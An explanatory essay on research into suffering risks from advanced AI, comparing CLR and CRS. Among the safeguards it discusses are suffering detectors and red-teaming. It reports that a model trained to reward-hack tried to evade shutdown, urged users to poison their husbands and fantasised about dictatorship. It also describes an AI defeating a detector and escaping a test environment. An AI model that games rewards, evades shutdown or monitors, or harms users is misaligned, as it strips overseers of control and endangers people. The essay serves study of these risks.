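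Developers can already train language models to use a fallback on ordinary tasks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes rewarding models most for success, less for an explicit fallback and least for an error. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, the most cautious model reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by 3.1% compared with training that rewarded success alone. The parallel with a backup utility function is loose, because the model learned when it was unlikely to solve a problem, whereas the backup has to take over when the AI is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

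CLR has continued to work on limiting the damage from misaligned AI. In *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) presented CLR research on training language models to fail less severely, motivated partly by s-risks.

### Detecting and formalising suffering

Most of these safeguards need a way to detect suffering. Baumann thinks this would be easier with a technical definition than with a philosophical one such as "a conscious experience of subjectively negative valence". As an example of how to make philosophical concepts precise, he cites Oesterheld's work on preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether beings get what they want. Oesterheld formalises this view using Bayesian inference, a method for updating probabilities on evidence. According to the summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the result isn't immediately applicable.

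In *Training neural networks to detect suffering*, Baumann imagines a neural network that learns to detect suffering from labelled images, without needing a definition of it. Images of war atrocities and factory farms would be labelled "suffering", and an image of a library "no suffering". The detector could then monitor an AI's output and its predictions of the future, and shut the system down if necessary. It could also examine the AI's internal reasoning for "mindcrime", the mistreatment of minds that the AI simulates.

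But Baumann says that the naive version "is bound to fail" because the network would learn what suffering looks like in pictures and wouldn't recognise alien or digital forms of it. He proposes checking whether a network trained on images can also find suffering in fiction, though he thought this was infeasible with the methods of the time. Today's AI models can discuss suffering in both photographs and stories, so that step no longer looks like the obstacle. However, they learn from human descriptions of people and animals, which provide little evidence about whether a computation suffers.

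Another option is to infer suffering from behaviour. If an agent struggles to prevent an outcome, the AI could conclude that the outcome may involve suffering. Brian Tomasik pointed out that an AI could get around this by removing the agent's ability to struggle. Baumann therefore prefers to ask whether the agent *would* struggle if it could, though answering that requires an accurate model of the agent's mind.

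Even for animals, where detection is more advanced, it is unclear what the detectors measure. Baumann mentions a system built by Cambridge researchers to assess pain in sheep. Faunalytics' *Automated Pain Detection In Farmed Animals* summarises a paper that questions whether any objective measurement can fully capture pain, since pain is tied to individual experience. I think this objection doesn't rule out detectors altogether, because vets treat animals in pain without resolving that question. But vets can draw on the similarities between animals' bodies and our own, and there is much less to go on with software.

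In *What are the Red Flags for Neural Network Suffering?*, Hobbhahn and Kirchner (2022) looked for evidence of whether artificial neural networks suffer. They reviewed neuroscience and behavioural arguments, but thought it more promising to ask when suffering would be an optimal strategy for a network to learn in training. Their main finding was that artificial suffering is very poorly understood. If so, a detector could do well on every example its designers had labelled and still miss the digital minds that Baumann worries about most.

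Baumann would also like formal descriptions of dangerous behaviour, such as extortion. These could avoid some of the questions about consciousness, since a threat can be recognisable even if no one knows what its victim feels. But he says a rigorous definition of extortion is still hard to find.

### Using AI to find failures

Baumann's proposal for adversarial architectures builds on work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested using "red teams" to make AI systems more robust against catastrophic failure. A highly capable AI would search for situations in which a new AI might cause an s-risk. If it found any, developers would use them in the next round of training, and if it found none, that would be some evidence that the new AI was safe. Baumann hopes this would be more reliable than having people think up tests for every possible failure.

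He notes in a footnote that the method works best if the searching AI is more capable than the one under test. This seriously limits its use on the most advanced system in existence, since developers have nothing stronger to test it with. A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of safety when failures are rare or hard to recognise.

His other version is a debate. Team A, made up of AI systems, tries to convince a human judge that a plan is good, while Team B tries to show that it is flawed. Baumann adds a Team C, which argues that the plan would lead to an s-risk. Suppose Team A proposes to forecast the economy by simulating a billion detailed people. Team B might object that the forecast would be inaccurate. Team C would point out that the simulated people might suffer, which would be easy to overlook if the forecast were excellent. The judge still has to decide whether Team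 C is right, and so faces the same uncertainty about digital minds as the designers of a detector.

Safety researchers now routinely search for inputs that break a model's safeguards. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, for example, includes six jailbreaks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests. Baumann's search would need a different target, such as situations in which an AI resorts to extortion or creates suffering minds.

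### Testing AI with harmless goals

Baumann thinks it's unreasonable to expect an AI that unexpectedly escapes from a test environment to pursue human values. But developers might still be able to keep it from causing astronomical suffering by giving it a simple, benign goal during testing.

Gloor had called these "dummy goals". A good one would be easy to program and pose problems interesting enough for researchers to track the AI's progress. It would also produce a decent outcome in the unlikely event of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence. Gloor thought that developers who weren't otherwise worried about safety might be willing to use one at an early stage.

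A modest goal isn't necessarily safe, though. Gloor compares an AI that tries to make as many paper clips as possible with one that only tries to protect a single paper clip. The first has a reason to turn nearly everything into paper clips, which leaves few resources for anything else. The second has plenty left for research, simulations and defence, which might create suffering minds. Gloor tentatively concludes that the paper clip protector could be worse, although it may also be easier to compromise with.

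This complicates the case for capping an AI's other goals at 500. The cap lets a penalty for suffering outweigh those goals, but if the penalty fails, an AI that easily reaches its cap may have vast resources left to make sure it stays at the cap.

Baumann's own concern is that the environment must be complex enough to test what an advanced AI can do. He suggests leaving out the most dangerous kinds of reasoning if possible, and in particular designing tests so that an unsafe AI wouldn't model other minds. An AI that doesn't model minds can't mistreat simulated ones and would find it hard to extort anybody. This approach suits language models poorly, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote, much of which is about what people think and want.

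Training an AI on harmless tasks can also have harmful effects. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in the scoring of small, harmless tasks such as writing poetry or simple code. After this training, GPT-4.1 fantasised about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Developers who choose a benign test goal therefore also need to check what else the AI learns while pursuing it.

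### Gloor's criticism of the list

The sharpest criticism of the list appears in the comments under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. The page doesn't name the critic, but he refers to *Suffering-focused AI safety* as his own work, and Gloor is its only author. He writes that most of the ideas in his paper now seem to him inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment, and that he dislikes many of Baumann's ideas for similar reasons.

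Gloor tentatively prefers work on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals, along with "pivotal acts" (decisive uses of AI to make the world safer) that wouldn't require anyone to specify human values completely first. Baumann doesn't defend the list in his reply.

"Clumsy" seems a fair description of a hard-coded rule against suffering, which Baumann himself says faces "a plethora of conceptual and practical problems". It also fits safeguards that are separate from an AI's goals and give it a reason to remove them. It is less fair to backup utility functions, which are an attempt to take away that reason. Gloor's preferred topics are mostly about conflict, so they would do little to stop an AI from creating suffering minds that it finds useful.

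A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk version had a more practical objection. The reader expected the AI safety community to have only marginal influence on how AI develops, and concluded that it should push for the simplest change that the largest coalition could support. The reader suggested a "right-to-exit", presumably a way for a suffering mind to leave its situation or stop existing, but conceded that this would select for agents that give too little weight to suffering, because the others would leave. Baumann asked what exactly the term meant and why such a right would be simpler than his measures.

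CLR's later priorities are closer to Gloor's than to Baumann's list. Its two current research agendas are on safe Pareto improvements and on the personas that language models adopt.

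## The Center for Reducing Suffering and how it differs from the Center on Long-Term Risk

While CLR narrowed its work to AI, Baumann's interests were widening, and in 2020 he and Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). In a fundraising post on the CRS blog that November, Baumann wrote that in the first year they had officially set up the organisation, launched its website and published articles on suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and cause prioritisation. CRS's research still centres on these three topics.

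Much of the work on suffering-focused ethics consists of responses to critics. Between May and July 2022, Vinding published replies to the philosophers Toby Ord, Johan Gustafsson and Richard Yetter Chappell, and comments on a paper by Andreas Mogensen. Another CRS researcher, Teo Ajantaival, wrote *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), a book about theories on which the only positive value is the reduction of something bad.

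The research on s-risks covers how they could come about and what could prevent them. In February 2021, for example, Vinding and Baumann argued that most discussions consider only how much suffering humanity might cause. If alien civilisations could cause s-risks too, humanity might be able to prevent some of them, so it could either greatly increase or greatly reduce the total amount of suffering.

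Cause prioritisation means working out which practical projects would reduce suffering most. The Center for Reducing Suffering wants this research to lead to specific policy recommendations. It cites Vinding's book *Reasoned Politics* (2022), which separates reflection on values from factual beliefs.

CRS doesn't mind who does the research. It hopes to start a larger project across many academic disciplines and to pass the results to the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements. It also wants to leave future "suffering reducers" with better ideas, contacts and institutions than exist now, and compares this to investing money to give more later.

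### From safeguards to risk factors

Baumann's 2017 list consisted of safety measures for AI systems. His book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) covers much more, including risk factors, moral advocacy and politics. He wrote it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, because he felt they had somewhat neglected s-risks.

A risk factor is a condition that makes s-risks more likely or more severe without being an s-risk itself, much as high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke. Political polarisation is an example, because hostile factions are more likely to threaten each other or fight a war with advanced technology, and less likely to agree on precautions.

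Working on risk factors can help without anyone having to guess which scenario will happen. Suppose an s-risk could come about in 20 unrelated ways, each with a probability of 0.1%, for a total of about 2%. Completely preventing one of them would lower the total to 1.9%, while weakening a risk factor so that all 20 become a tenth less likely would lower it to 1.8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much reducing polarisation would reduce s-risks. Many people already work on polarisation for other reasons, so neglectedness is a weaker argument for working on it than for technical work on s-risks.

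CRS says that society routinely ignores beings without political power, such as animals and future generations. It describes this as a basic obstacle, which moral advocacy addresses. In a 2020 post on the CRS blog, Baumann criticised effective altruists who see little long-term value in animal advocacy, and animal advocates who see little relevance in longtermism. He argued that concern for nonhuman beings is a key factor in how well the long-term future goes. This fits his 2018 concession that if people can align an AI with any goal, the remaining problem may no longer be technical.

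Baumann also wrote an article with David Althaus of CLR on reducing the risk from malevolent people in power. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites it as an example of an idea that other groups might take up, but claims only part of the credit because of Althaus's role.

### Similar values, different research

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have similar values. In its *About us*, CRS holds that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it and whenever it occurs, including the suffering of wild animals, invertebrates and possibly artificial beings. CLR's main ethical focus, according to its own *About us*, is reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and potential artificial minds. CLR believes that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, but it pursues this priority within "commonsensical value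 pluralism". Both groups stress cooperation with people who have other priorities.

CRS and CLR differ more in what they study. CRS develops and promotes suffering-focused ethics, while CLR's stated goal is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI. In 2026, CLR has two main research agendas.

The first concerns model personas, which are characters a language model can take on, each with its own traits and motives. CLR studies which kinds of training produce harmful personas and how developers can prevent them.

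The other agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes in bargaining that leave no party worse off. CLR is working out how AI companies could make transformative AI more likely to use SPIs. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

The work on personas grew out of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) explains that malicious personas are especially worrying for s-risks because an AI that wants others to suffer could cause an agential s-risk, whereas one that merely pursues the wrong goal might not.

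CLR's researchers led work on inoculation prompting, a countermeasure in which developers add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Training then puts less pressure on the model to learn that behaviour as part of its general character, so the model is less likely to show it once the instruction is removed. Anthropic found that the technique prevented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and the emergent misalignment that results from it. A 2026 CLR publication, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examines a confounding factor in this research.

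CLR has also tested whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it recently decided to focus specifically on malevolent personas. This brings its technical work close to the subject of Baumann and Althaus's article, but with AI systems in place of human leaders.

The SPI agenda is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, CLR held a workshop on proposals for AI companies, and outside participants said that the concepts needed more work and that CLR should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR published a new agenda in April and has since begun testing whether models will make commitments that would unwisely rule out SPIs. For example, an AI that irrevocably promises never to renegotiate might be unable to accept a deal that would benefit everyone.

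CLR says a lack of staff is holding this agenda back. Of its eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas and only one on SPIs. The eighth worked on broader strategy for reducing s-risks, which is closer to what CRS does.

### Money and people

CRS is tiny, with an annual budget that has historically been around $125,000. In a funding appeal, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. It had just grown from three people to seven, equivalent to about five full-time staff. Even if all $200,000 went to pay, that would be only $40,000 per full-time position. When a reader asked how the budget could be so low, one of the founders explained that pay was moderate and that he didn't need a regular salary.

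Individual donors provide all of this money, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), but CRS was looking into applying for outside funding. Its plans for 2026 included a second introductory fellowship on s-risks, more events, and experiments with video.

CLR spent £2,355,759 in 2024, or roughly $3 million, which is about 24 times CRS's usual budget. This sum includes £137,486 in grants to others, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

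Even that figure exaggerates the difference in research capacity, because CLR was leaving an expensive London office. Rent, maintenance, expected repairs to the old office and depreciation came to almost £1 million, more than the £857,000 it spent on staff. Most of the depreciation came from writing off improvements to that office. But CLR's staff costs alone were still about nine times CRS's usual budget.

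Most of CLR's money comes from institutions. Grants made up £2.09 million of its £2.31 million income in 2024, and its institutional funders include Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The Charity Commission's register lists 17 employees for that year. By November 2026, CLR's team page listed nine staff, plus four research affiliates who work independently on related topics.

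The two organisations also share people. Baumann has been a CLR trustee since 1 December 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees* list, and CLR's team page still includes him. CLR's trustees are unpaid. They control how the charity uses its money and appoint new trustees, but leave daily operations to its managers. Baumann therefore helps oversee CLR while doing research at CRS. Brian Tomasik, whose essays inspired FRI, advises both.

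Vinding, one of CRS's two founders and the author of much of its work on ethics, left in 2026 "to pursue independent research", according to the *About* page on his website. That year he had also published *Compassionate Purpose*, a book about how to devote one's life to reducing suffering without burning out.

### Focused or open-ended research?

The Center for Reducing Suffering describes itself as "agnostic" about how best to influence transformative AI. It says this is because nobody knows whether, when or in what form powerful AI will emerge, and it warns against concentrating on a specific scenario, such as a rapid takeover by a single system.

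Gloor's preference for work on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals suggests a narrower strategy. The argument for it is that the most promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on how AI systems work and how developers train them. Researchers with only a general interest in reducing suffering can't work out which training methods make a model spiteful, or whether a model can reliably carry out a surrogate goal. They need to specialise, and to do so before companies settle on their methods.

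The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) bases its case for open-ended research partly on psychology. It cites a study in which participants received two competing hypotheses and tended to ignore the less plausible one when making predictions, even though they agreed that it deserved some weight.

This could lead to bad decisions. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a single AI takes over and a 40% chance that many AIs share power. One project would do 10 units of good in the first case and 10 units of harm in the second. Another would do 4 units of good in both. The first project has an expected value of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) and the second has an expected value of 4, but someone who considers only the more likely scenario will choose the first.

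This is a good reason to check a plan against several scenarios, but it doesn't show that each organisation should study all of them, because a field can cover many scenarios while its members specialise. With about five full-time positions, CRS would struggle to study ethics, politics and AI in depth. CLR's programme for independent affiliates lets it explore other ideas without giving up its main agendas.

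CRS's uncertainty about whether powerful AI will emerge also looks dated now that AI systems can complete software tasks that take people more than a day. Its uncertainty about the form it will take is more reasonable. CLR's research on personas, for example, may be of little use if future systems no longer resemble today's language models. Research on SPIs is more likely to remain useful, because the theory applies to any agents that bargain.

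The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has paid much more attention to AI in 2026. Six of the 20 posts on its blog from January to early November are mainly about AI, whereas no post from November 2020 to the end of 2025 has AI in its title. CRS also now describes its mission as giving particular attention to worst-case outcomes from advanced AI or expansion into space.

CRS approaches AI differently from CLR. Its posts include *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, *Basic Rights for AIs* and *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, which deal with institutions and moral status rather than training methods. *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, from April, treats the priority of AI as an open question. Baumann's November post, *Decomposing the Core Question*, addresses the general problem of how to reduce suffering with limited resources.

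### Can anyone know whether this work helps?

The more radical cluelessness objection applies to both organisations. It holds that the long-term effects of our actions are so hard to predict that we have no idea whether trying to prevent s-risks will reduce suffering or increase it. For example, surrogate goals make threats less destructive but might also lead to more of them.

This objection persuaded CLR's executive director, Jesse Clifton, who stepped down in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning whether they do good or harm overall. The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the board, which included Baumann, and the rest of the staff had not. Clifton thought it no longer made sense for him to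 lead CLR, and took a part-time job that included directing grants for animal welfare. He has since joined CLR's board.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has responded by studying how its work could backfire, which it calls "strategic readiness" research. The research aims to identify when work on personas and SPIs is safe to put into practice, and when promoting SPIs would make agents less likely to use them. This may reveal particular dangers, but someone who fully accepts the cluelessness objection will doubt that any list of them can be complete enough.

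Vinding replied to the objection in June 2025, in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*. Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless, but argues that we can still have reason to reduce suffering if we are. Suppose you are 95% convinced that all consequences matter, however remote, and 5% convinced that you should consider only those you can realistically assess. If you are clueless about the remote consequences, only the second view can give you a reason to choose one action over another, so you should follow it even though you find it much less plausible.

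He illustrates the second view with two simple models that give less weight to later consequences. In one, the population grows steadily and 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years, which corresponds to a discount rate of between 0.7% and 1% a year. In the other, civilisation expands into space and almost all the value lies within 10,000 years. Vinding calls the result "medium-termism". He stresses that discounting by time is only one way to limit which consequences count, and that the right limit remains an open question.

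The reply works better for reducing suffering in general than for preventing s-risks. If only the consequences we can assess count, helping animals in factory farms is an easy choice, but the effects of a proposal to change how future AIs bargain may not count at all. Clifton's move into animal welfare is consistent with Vinding's argument. Discounting by time also conflicts with CRS's principle that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, although Vinding could answer that he gives the discounted view little weight.

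In a second essay that August, Vinding argued that people could rely on virtue if no view about consequences gave them any guidance. He imagined a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people on a large scale, and argued that a compassionate general would do so without first working out the effects over the next million years. He also argued that someone who could save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive would show more compassion by saving the 1,000. In both cases, it is obvious who the victims are and how to help them. With s-risks, a compassionate person would still have to find out which actions help, which nobody can do if the cluelessness objection is right.
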